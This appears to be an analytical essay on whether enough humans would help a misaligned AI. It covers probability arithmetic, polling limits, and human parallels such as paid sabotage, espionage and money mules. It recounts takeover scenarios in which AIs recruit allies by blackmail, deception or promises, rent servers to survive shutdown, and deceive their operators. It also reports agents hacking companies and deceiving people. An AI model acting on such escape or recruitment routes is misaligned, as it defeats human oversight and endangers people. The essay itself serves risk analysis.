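# The argument that some fraction of humanity will always help a misaligned AI

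## What the argument claims and where it comes from

An AI system is software that runs on computers people own, power and repair. A common reply to warnings about dangerous AI is that such a system has no body, so it would eventually need people to do physical work for it, and people who understood what the work was for would refuse. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes a sceptical passage saying that few robots, if any, can fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The commenter expects robots to catch up soon, and suggests that governments consider banning the ones that could do this work so that computers still need people to maintain them.

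The argument that some fraction of humanity will always help a misaligned AI responds to the claim that people could stop such an AI by refusing to help it. Proponents accept that an AI would need human help, at least for a while, but doubt that enough people would refuse. Among roughly eight billion people, they say, some would help for money, some out of conviction and some by mistake. They conclude that an AI could find enough helpers that nobody should count on human refusal to stop it.

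Even if that is right, it answers only part of the objection. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that writers of extinction scenarios treat the physical world as a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. Kaveh argues that hauling the material for a machine civilisation across the globe takes a long time, and that coordinating a worldwide operation without anyone noticing would be logistically impossible. Even a million willing helpers would have to wait for the material to arrive. A reader can therefore accept everything the argument implies about people and still reject a particular scenario because its logistics are implausible.

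### The terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The definition does not require malice or an inner life, though headlines in 2026 often called AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects that word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Human refusal, considered here as a safeguard against takeover, means people declining to do what a misaligned AI needs done.

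A knowing helper assists an AI while aware that it is acting against human interests or without authority. This includes someone who reluctantly gives in to an AI's blackmail, if they understand what is behind the threat. An unwitting helper assists without knowing who is asking or what the task is for. Someone who runs an errand for a chatbot is unwitting if they do not know what the errand is part of, even if they know they are dealing with a chatbot.

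People can refuse to help a misaligned AI only if they know they would be helping one, so even someone with strong principles may help it unwittingly.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human population is very large.
2. People differ widely in their motives and in how well they judge a request.
3. An AI connected to the internet can reach a very large number of them.
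4. A plan for takeover, or for some step towards it, needs the help of only a few.
5. Therefore human refusal is not a reliable barrier to such a plan.

Hardly anyone disputes that there are many people or that they differ. The claim that an AI can reach them is nearly as hard to dispute if the AI can send messages. But asking people for something improper is riskier than just contacting them, because a recipient may show the message to the police as evidence.

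The argument depends mostly on the claim that a plan needs only a few people. Those few must be particular people, with a certain skill, a certain job or a key to a certain door. The people who meet that description (the qualified pool) are a different group from the large population in the first premise. Suppose the willing share (the fraction of a group who would knowingly help if asked) is one in a million, a figure invented for illustration. There would then be eight thousand willing people worldwide, but very probably none among the forty who can enter a given control room. The conclusion follows from the four premises only if one adds that some of the willing people are also qualified.

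The argument also depends on other unstated assumptions. The AI has to find willing helpers before it alarms too many other people. The helpers have to do the work properly and keep at it, often alongside strangers, on instructions from something they have never met. These assumptions don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that the size of the human population, which makes the argument sound so strong at first, supports it less than it seems to.

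Unwitting help eases some of these difficulties. If a misaligned AI can split its plan into ordinary-looking jobs, it can use anyone who does such jobs for a living, and the plan doesn't depend on how many people would knowingly help. This is why the second premise mentions judgement as well as motive.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Some fraction of humanity will always help" can express at least three claims, and they differ enormously in strength.

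The mildest version of the argument is that somebody, somewhere, would give a misaligned AI some help. A few documented cases of people doing what an AI system asked, or rallying to its side, are enough to establish this when combined with ordinary knowledge of how much people differ. But this version is nearly useless for judging a scenario, since "some help" might mean only a supportive post on social media.

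The next claim, a sufficiency claim, is that enough competent people would help with a given plan. The evidence for it has to concern that plan, including how many people it needs and with what skills, what share of people in comparable positions have accepted comparable offers from human recruiters, and how many of those approached told somebody. The answer can differ between plans. An AI might need only a day to find someone to lease a warehouse, but it might never get several officers at the same military site to act together.

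The boldest version, a futility claim, is that refusal never makes a difference. Because it covers every plan and every AI, one credible case in which refusal stopped a plan, or delayed it until people could respond, would refute it. Supporting it is much harder, because its defenders would have to show that an AI refused in one place always has another route, and always has it in time. They usually suppose an AI so capable that it can get around any obstacle. But then the conclusion rests entirely on the AI's supposed capability, and the variety of human motives is irrelevant.

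It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another because "always" means something different in each. In the existence claim, it means that at any moment somebody would help; in the sufficiency claim, that every plan will find the people it needs; and in the futility claim, that nothing people decide will matter. Suppose a forecaster writes a scenario in which the staff of a power station refuse an AI's instructions and the takeover stalls. A critic calls this naive because someone will always help. The critic's evidence is that, out of billions of people, somebody will do odd things for a stranger online, but the conclusion is about a few hundred people at one plant, and the evidence doesn't show what they would do.

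The opposite mistake, answering a claim about unwitting helpers with a claim about knowing ones, is just as easy to make. For example, another forecaster might describe an AI that hires a thousand construction workers through an ordinary contractor, and a critic might object that humans would never betray their own species. But the workers in this scenario have only been offered a building job, and nobody has asked them to betray anyone.

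The conclusion of the argument is also weaker than people tend to remember. It is only that refusal is unreliable, and an unreliable barrier can still be very useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal would defeat six takeover plans in ten. Four would still succeed, which is too many to rely on refusal alone, but without refusal all ten would succeed. Refusal can also help without defeating a plan outright, by forcing an AI to approach more people or settle for a slower method, which gives defenders time and gives somebody a reason to raise the alarm. The unreliability of refusal is therefore a reason to add other safeguards, such as monitoring and the ability to shut systems down, rather than to dismiss refusal. Equally, showing that most people would refuse does not show that refusal is enough.

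### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no single author. Parts of it appear in writing about how an AI without a body could act in the world, usually as one item in a longer list.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an early example. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised its sixth chapter in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers", including the ability to manipulate human psychology and to quickly generate great wealth that the AI or any human allies would control. The AI can also hack into software across the world and develop new weapons, so human help is one resource among several.

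Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on AI having superpowers, which makes his version more useful for a question about helpers. He asks whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if, for whatever reason, they coordinated to overthrow it. By defeat he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. His case relies on how many copies could run at once. If training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computing power used for training could supply 10^16 seconds of running time. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky chose these figures to illustrate an arrival date around 2036, and other assumptions would change them greatly. For the argument about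 helpers, the figures mainly support the premise about reach, because a population of that size could hold a great many conversations at once.

Karnofsky discusses human allies when he considers the obvious countermeasure of switching off the servers. To survive that, the AIs would need property of their own, safe from shutdown, where they could run computers and eventually factories. He suggests they might get people to provide it through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or sincere promises. They could promise that AIs will probably end up in charge somehow, and "we'll treat you better when we do." The allies would receive valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and would rent servers and acquire property in their own names. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. Threats might also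 work on powerful people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

This takes only a few allies, at least at the start. Karnofsky describes a variant where people have deliberately kept the number of advanced AIs low. In it, a single AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruit "a few human allies" and earn money until those allies are running a huge number of AIs. He suggests that, from outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

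Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown speculative. He offers examples of what could happen and does not estimate what proportion of people would accept such a promise or give in to such a threat. The examples make the sufficiency claim plausible for one undemanding task, renting things, which an enormous number of people could do. They support the claim much less for plans that need rare skills.

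He also describes ways AIs could operate without human allies. They might deceive the company that runs them, so that its server farm appears to be doing profitable work while serving as their headquarters. They might also pose as an ordinary customer, since nobody has to rent computing time in person. Refusal would therefore be an incomplete safeguard even if everyone were certain to refuse a misaligned AI, because these plans don't require anyone to help knowingly.

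One of Karnofsky's comparisons is weaker. He doubts that warning signs would let people stop a takeover in time, and compares the AIs to rebels in civil wars and revolutions, who start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. But humans can mobilise quickly too, and both sides in a civil war usually include many people who stand to gain from winning. An AI whose takeover would harm nearly everyone would have fewer natural supporters than most rebels do, though how many fewer would depend on what it could credibly promise.

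In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking users, or just by asking them. They compare it to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison. They give three modest real examples. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter users, many users demanded it back, though the model had made no effort to recruit them. Language models organised an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

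These cases establish the existence claim fairly comfortably, but they give less support to the sufficiency claim. The people who wanted GPT-4o back were customers making a lawful complaint that required little of them, and the people who turned up for the parade thought they were only attending a parade. Neither group had to weigh a serious risk or a serious wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that these systems were not trying to get human help, and they ask the reader to imagine what a capable AI could achieve if it tried. That is a reasonable question, but imagining the answer does not produce a numerical estimate.

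The same page contains the lowest estimate of how much help a plan might need, which is that a superintelligent AI might require only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". This illustrates the fourth premise. Two people might be enough, but almost none of the world's eight billion people have that access, so what matters is the share who are willing among those who work in such places or could get into them.

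Elsewhere in the supplement, under *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the futility claim. They ask whether, in a world with tighter defences, a laboratory abroad would make dangerous genetic material for a high enough price if American regulators stopped laboratories at home from doing so. They leave this as a question. They argue more firmly that closing one channel would not help for long, because a superintelligence would find another. It might start a cult or a religion, buy robots and build its own laboratory, or do something nobody can foresee today. They think the time to stop such a system is before anyone builds it. This reasoning holds if the AI is as capable as they suppose. If it is weaker, each refusal that forces it to look for another channel delays it and exposes it again, so the conclusion no longer follows.

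These authors focus mostly on what an AI could do and say little about the people who would help it. An essay on "human traitors", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 April 2025, is about those helpers. Its author describes it as half an April Fools' joke and half serious. The author says that writers on AI risk usually imagine an AI that acts alone or one that manipulates people who would oppose its final aim if they knew it. The essay also considers people who suspect or know the aim and help anyway.

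The author divides people who would help a misaligned AI into two groups. "Rationalists" share the AI's goals. "Believers", or friends, care about the AI itself and will support whatever it is trying to do. For example, suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips seizes control of the world's nuclear weapons. The rationalists consider this an improvement on the present and accept that a few million people will die. The believers have no interest in paperclips but take the AI's side anyway. The author expects believers to be the greater danger, since an AI that had been somebody's companion since childhood could ask a great deal of them. Shutdown measures that depend on an authorised person could then fail if that person were loyal to the AI.

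The division is useful because the two groups would stop helping an AI in different circumstances. Someone who helps because of a shared goal has a reason to stop if they discover that the AI's real goal is different. Someone devoted to the AI itself might keep helping even then. But the essay does not estimate the size of either group. Its author held the draft back for two years for lack of numbers, then published it without them, conceding that "current research is not enough to put numbers to this impact."

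Events have since tested the premise that an AI might act without permission, but have barely tested the premises about people. By late 2026 AI agents had repeatedly acted without authorisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies, and Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers tests in which agents tried to deceive real people. Nobody has publicly reported a takeover attempt with human accomplices. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape and the infiltration of organisations from inside as hypothetical. On 30 November, *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) traced the year's headlines to three failures of computing infrastructure and one controlled study.

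## Why a large population does not guarantee the right helper

The claim that somebody among billions would help a misaligned AI rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose each of N people has the same chance p of being willing to help knowingly, and one person's willingness has no bearing on another's. The expected number of willing people is then N times p. Each person is unwilling with probability 1 − p, so all N are unwilling with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is willing is therefore

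1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. It therefore depends almost entirely on the product Np, the expected number of suitable helpers.

Suppose each person has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being willing to help, a figure invented for illustration. Among 8 billion people, we would expect about 800,000 willing helpers. The probability of having none, written as a decimal, would start with more than 347,000 zeros after the decimal point.

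In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a similar argument about a different danger, a technology so simple that any individual could use it to destroy a city. He thinks it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that hundreds of people would do so if a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among the motives.

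The law of large numbers implies that the share of willing people in a large group will be close to p, the probability that any one person is willing, but it does not show that p is large enough to matter. If p were one in a trillion, the expected number of helpers on Earth would be 0.008. That estimate of p would be far too low for a well-paid favour, but perhaps not for an act that the helper expects to kill their own children. There is no single p for humanity, because willingness depends on what the AI asks, what it offers and what people know about it.

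### From the world to the qualified pool

Bostrom's argument also requires that some of the people willing to do the terrible thing are able to do it. He calls those who are able "empowered actors". If only one person in a million would choose to launch a nuclear first strike, he writes, it is not so alarming that a handful of actors can launch one.

The same applies to helpers. Suppose a plan needs someone with access to a particular facility, and 500 people have it (also an invented number). With the same willing share of one in 10,000, the expected number of willing people is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Doubling the world's population would not change that chance if only the same 500 people had access.

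The table gives the chance that at least one person is willing to help, for several pools of people. All the figures for the share of people who are willing are invented, and so are the three smallest pools.

| People in the pool | Willing share 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
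| 180,000 | almost certain | almost certain | 16% |
| 8 billion | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |

The argument sounds unanswerable because it takes the whole world as the pool. As the bottom row shows, the chance is then the same for any share in the table, so nobody needs to know p. In a small pool, p matters a great deal. Halving it in the pool of 500 cuts the chance from 4.9% to about 2.5%, while halving it worldwide still leaves 400,000 willing people.

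The pool of 180,000 comes from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many people can destroy it. Sotos counts only people who have everything needed to do so, including a way to deliver the weapon. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are fairly well known. For biotechnology he uses a rough proxy, the about 180,000 people who published at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

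*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how strongly civilisation's expected survival time depends on the number of people able to end it. On the assumption that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years with 180,000 such people and 251 years with 2,755.

Proponents can reasonably reply that an AI can choose its plan and so, to some extent, its pool of possible helpers. If any of 200 similar facilities would do, each with 500 staff, the pool grows to 100,000 people and the expected number of willing ones to ten. Hundreds of millions of adults could rent servers, which is the task Karnofsky gives to human allies. A pool can also grow over time. If one facility replaced its entire staff every year, 5,000 people would work there over a decade, and the chance that at least one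 of them was willing would be 39%. So anyone whose argument relies on a small pool has to show that the plan needs those people, at that site, within that time.

Still, willing people can help an AI only if it can find them. If one person in 10,000 were willing, an AI choosing people at random would have to ask about 10,000 of them, on average, before one agreed, and any of the others might report it. It would do better if it could tell in advance who was likely to agree.

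### When the people in a pool differ

The formula gives everyone in the pool the same chance of being willing, but employers who guard something dangerous usually choose their staff with care. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to certain laboratories more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk while only specialists can use a dangerous technique. He also notes that without global coordination, bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules. Suppose vetting cut the willing share in the pool of 500 from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one willing person would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. Nobody knows whether existing vetting would reduce the share that much. Screeners tend to look for debts, criminal records and foreign ties, and a person who would side with an AI may have none of these.

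Self-selection has the opposite effect, because people who want to help an AI may seek out the jobs that would let them. Sotos considers the extreme case, someone who acquires a dangerous skill in order to use it. That person's probability of using it is 1, so the reliability of everyone else no longer matters. Even a less determined person can account for most of the risk. When *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives just one of its 2,755 entities a 15% annual chance, the median survival time drops from 251 years to 4.2. Likewise, if one member of the vetted pool of 500 had a 10% chance of being willing, the chance for the whole pool would be about 10%, nearly all of it due to that one person. Measuring the share of willing people in the general population would not reveal that the pool included such a person.

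The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues share managers, news and worries about layoffs, so their willingness may rise and fall together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nobody in the pool of 500 would help in ordinary times, but that in a crisis, which has a 1% chance of happening, each person would have a 1% chance of being willing. The average willing share is still one in 10,000, and the expected number of willing people is still 0.05. But the chance of at least one falls from 4.9% to about 1%, while the chance of two or more rises from about 0.12% to 0.96%, because willing people now tend to appear several at a time. Shared circumstances make a plan that needs one insider harder and a plan that needs several easier. An AI that could wait for the crisis, or cause it, would have much better odds than these.

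It is uncertain how far opinion moves in this way. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when political leaders use pro-violence rhetoric, support for violence rises among their followers. But the paper's own survey of 8,248 American adults found only small changes in such support between 2024 and 2025, even though the presidency had changed hands.

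A pool can also produce a helper when everyone in it means well. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people share a goal, judge the evidence differently and can each act alone. Whether someone acts then depends on the person who misjudges the action most badly. All 500 people at the facility might want to protect the public, and one of them might decide that obeying the AI would do that.

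### Why polls cannot measure the willing share

Asking people whether they would help is an unreliable way to estimate p, because a few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything. Scott Alexander's *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013) discusses an American telephone poll in which 4% of respondents said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Alexander finds it plausible that all of them pressed the wrong key, went along with the pollster, resented the call or were joking. He wishes such polls included a question that nobody could sincerely answer yes to, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, so that pollsters could subtract the yes answers from their other results.

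Subtracting false answers might help with a belief that 13% of people report, but it cannot recover a share of one in 10,000. A poll of 100,000 people would include ten sincere helpers among about 4,000 people who gave a false yes. Even if the pollster knew that the rate of false yeses was exactly 4%, the poll would need about 15 million respondents for an extra hundredth of a percentage point to exceed the usual margin of error.

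The noise also varies from question to question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed themselves up to take polls. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented, 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, 9% claimed payments from a government agency that ceased to exist in 1920, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Subtracting one of these figures from another could create or erase a share of willing people hundreds of times larger than one in 10,000.

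Better survey methods reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Pew study of more than 60,000 interviews, classed 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources as bogus, and 84% of these had passed a standard attention check. In panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, only 1% were bogus, but that is still a hundred times one in 10,000.

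The choice of polling method can greatly change a result. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) examines an opt-in poll in which 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026) explains that fraudsters have begun using AI to fill in opt-in surveys in bulk for the rewards.

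Surveys about political violence are the closest comparison to the question about helpers, because they too ask people to admit to something serious and illegal. Their estimates have also fallen as researchers measured support more carefully. The Polarization Research Lab summarises work that put median support at 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys, and found that much of the apparent support came from respondents who were not paying attention. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a research institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey that used AI to probe people's answers and also found far less support than recent polls.

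Even careful surveys find some support for violence. Between 2 and 3% of the randomly recruited panel used by Wintemute and colleagues said they were very or completely willing to commit violence themselves over the government's enforcement of its policies. That would be more than five million American adults, and far fewer have done so. Some respondents were presumably careless or joking. Others may have meant it when they answered, but would back out if they faced a real victim and a prison sentence.

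A poll could also undercount the people who would help a misaligned AI, since anyone who seriously intended to would have good reason to deny it. A poll result, whether 3% or 0%, would therefore be poor evidence of how many people would side with an AI against humanity.

### What a clean record would prove

Counting what people actually do avoids the jokers, but a count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. When no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, drug researchers use the "rule of three" to estimate how common the effect could still be. If an event never occurs among n people, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that regulators expect companies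 to apply it.

The rule follows from the formula for at least one helper. If each person helps with probability p, the chance that all n people refuse is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so unanimous refusal would be unlikely if p were above 3/n. Any lower value of p is compatible with it.

Suppose 500 people received a real offer from a misaligned AI and all refused. The share of similar people who would accept could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 60 times the hypothetical share of one in 10,000. Ruling out a share of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 refusals, and ruling out one in a million would take about 3 million.

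Nobody has nearly enough observations to know how rarely people would help a misaligned AI. An observation counts only if someone received a genuine request, understood what was asking, and gave an answer that researchers could learn about. The fact that billions of people have never helped a misaligned AI is not evidence that they would refuse, because no such AI has asked them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked before interpreting a count of zero. This is especially important here, because a helper who kept quiet would be missing from the record.

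Proponents who point to a single known helper still can't estimate the rate precisely. If one person in a million approached agreed to help, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000, at the same 95% level. Usually nobody knows how many people were approached, so the case shows that such people exist but gives no rate. The most useful evidence available comes from cases where human recruiters made real offers to people in sensitive jobs and somebody later counted both the offers and the acceptances.

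## People who would help for money

In recent years Russia and Iran have both paid strangers abroad to commit crimes, often without meeting them. Criminal gangs pay people to pass stolen money through their bank accounts, and North Korean workers have paid Americans to keep computers running at home. These are the closest human parallels to an AI that offers money over the internet, because the payer is far away, the workers may not know who is paying them, and the work can do serious harm.

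### Paid sabotage in Europe

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of sabotage and similar attacks that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 known perpetrators. About 95% of these people were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence.

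Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* cites a count limited to arson and serious sabotage, with two incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. All these figures are probably too low, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible.

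Money was the main motive for the perpetrators of Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. Some sympathised with the Kremlin, but all except one of those sympathisers also wanted payment. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) also concludes that Russia recruits them with money rather than ideology.

The pay was usually low. About half of the 172 travelled to the target country for the job, and most of these travellers received only a few hundred euros. Online channels with Russian backing offered British residents £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police car. The 26 people who were clearly pro-Kremlin often received several thousand euros, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

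At least 44 of these people had criminal records, 11 were under 18, and many of the others were refugees, unemployed or in debt. They were not typical Europeans, and the sums that tempted them might not tempt a salaried engineer.

Not all the recruits knew who they were working for. ICCT found that the youngest often had no idea who the client was, while all but one of the 26 Kremlin supporters knew they were working for Russian intelligence. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also mentions recruits who did not know they were working for Moscow. Nobody has published a figure for what share of all recruits knew.

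Their results were mixed. The German broadcaster DW reported on an earlier version of the list, which ran to July 2025 and contained 110 acts. The perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. That is a success rate of 81%, but the researchers thought significantly more plots had been foiled, and the successes include acts as minor as graffiti. One group burned down a London warehouse that held equipment for Ukraine. Two men who travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment could not get it to catch fire.

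In May 2026 Poland's internal security service said that Russia was shifting from individual recruits to "professional" networks. Perhaps Russia was dissatisfied with the recruits' work, though closer police attention could also explain the change.

### Israelis paid by Iran

The Israeli cases provide more evidence of what recruits knew and how many people refused the money. In June 2026, New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) reported at least 70 arrests, citing an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz. A month later, Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026) reported more than 60 espionage indictments. Shalev (2026) reported for the Israeli site Mako that most of the cases still had no verdict in October, so much of what follows is allegation.

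An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post sets out what Iran paid for different kinds of work.

| Task | Payment |
|---|---|
| Graffiti, or photographs of public places | $50–200 |
| Arson, or surveillance of malls and hospitals | $200–1,000 |
| Photographing military sites, or gathering intelligence on senior officials | $1,000–5,000 |
| Preparing an assassination | $60,000–200,000 (promised) |

Some individual payments were above these ranges and others were below. Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran* mentions a network of seven people who reportedly received about $300,000, and a soldier who received $21 and had spent a year and a half in prison. A 14-year-old earned about $1,170, according to IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*.

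The first case to draw wide attention was that of Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies who met Iranian agents to discuss killing Israel's prime minister. They paid him 5,000 euros for attending. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that he told his interrogators he did not know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars, adding, "We are only human." A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

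The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* examined 31 Iranian plots up to 2025 that involved more than 45 Israelis. At least 20 of the plots involved payment, and in 25 the recruits knew or suspected that they were working for Iran. Many recruits told themselves that their work fell short of real espionage.

New Lines Magazine, by contrast, describes most of the detainees as "clueless". The two accounts may be compatible, since someone can guess that the client is Iranian without knowing why the client wants a photograph of a marina.

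An indictment filed on 6 December 2026 shows that even members of one group can differ in how much they know about whom they are helping. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes five defendants aged 19 to 22. Two of them, a couple, allegedly filmed the home of an Iran researcher. One of the couple received $400, and they were promised $3,000 more if they located the researcher. Another defendant told two of the others that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of them allegedly replied that they should ask for more money.

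The same people also refused some of the work. The couple would not photograph a surveillance balloon once they learned it was at a military base. When the paymaster disliked one defendant's footage of a naval base, a member of the group asked a woman he knew to film it again. She recognised the base and said no. The same person may accept one task and refuse the next, so people can't be divided simply into those who would help and those who would not.

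None of the murder plots in the Washington Institute's study succeeded, though Israeli authorities say several came very close. Simpler work could go on for much longer. One group spied for about two years before the authorities noticed. A new assignment, to watch a senior military figure whom Iran wanted dead, gave it away.

It is unclear how many recruits had valuable access. New Lines Magazine reports that none of the detainees in the Haaretz investigation could see classified information. But the opinion article in The Jerusalem Post mentions two reservists accused of passing on information about the Iron Dome missile defence system, and Fox News reports that one Iron Dome reservist allegedly received $1,000. Most recruits were on the margins of society, but a few people in sensitive positions seem to have sold what they knew for small sums.

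### How many of those asked said yes

Estimating an acceptance rate requires knowing how many people received an offer. For Israel there are at least guesses. The opinion article says, without naming its source, that as many as 1,000 citizens may have been approached, while Israel Hayom (2025) put the number in the thousands.

Seventy arrests would be an acceptance rate of 7% if 1,000 people were approached, or 1.4% if 5,000 were. Either figure could be far off. Some people who accepted have presumably escaped arrest, and counting them would raise the rate. But if "approached" includes everyone who ignored a mass message, the true number might be 100,000, and the rate would fall to 0.07%. Even that is seven times the one in 10,000 used for illustration in the previous section.

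Seventy people is only about one in 140,000 of Israel's population of roughly ten million. A critic of the argument could cite that figure, and a proponent could cite 7% for the same arrests. The lower figure counts everyone who never received an offer as if they had refused one. The 7% is based on people whom Iran had some reason to approach, and they may have been poorer or angrier than the average Israeli.

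Refusals are harder to count than arrests, but some are reported. i24NEWS's *More than 100 Israelis report Iranian recruitment attempts* shows that many people told the authorities about an offer. An Israeli police officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post said that for every person who accepts, others break off contact and go to the police. The later section on informants discusses how such reports affect a plot.

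### Money mules and laptop hosts

A money mule moves criminal money, usually through their own bank account. Nearly any adult can do this, so the numbers are much larger. In 2021 a joint operation by police and banks identified 18,351 mules in two and a half months, according to the European Banking Federation. The federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) reports that the 2022 operation found 8,755. Its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that in 2023 police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter.

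These totals depend on how hard the police looked, so the drop after 2021 does not mean that people became more honest. Police presumably look at least as hard for saboteurs as for mules, yet they found more than 60 times as many mules in the 2023 operation as there are known perpetrators in four years of Russian sabotage. Moving money is easier than burning down a warehouse and feels less serious, and far more people are in a position to do it.

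The pay is low here too. OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* (2023) says that the suspects moved the money for "petty cash". The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering ‘mules’* notes that mules often take part unwittingly, so the totals mix knowing and unwitting helpers and cannot show how many people would knowingly launder money.

The Americans who hosted computers for North Korean workers gave a different kind of help, which lasted for years. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. She had kept company laptops running in her home so that IT workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. The scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home in 2023. She pleaded guilty to fraud and identity theft, so she knew the work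 was illegal, whatever she believed about her clients.

Chapman's case may be the most relevant one for judging AI scenarios, because the human allies Karnofsky describes would do similar work, renting servers and holding property in their own names. This work requires reliability more than expertise, and Chapman was reliable for about three years.

### Americans with secrets to sell

The best evidence on plans that require a particular insider comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research body. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began.

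| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Money was the only motive | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Passed information to a recipient | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Received no payment (where known) | 35% | 60% | 68% |

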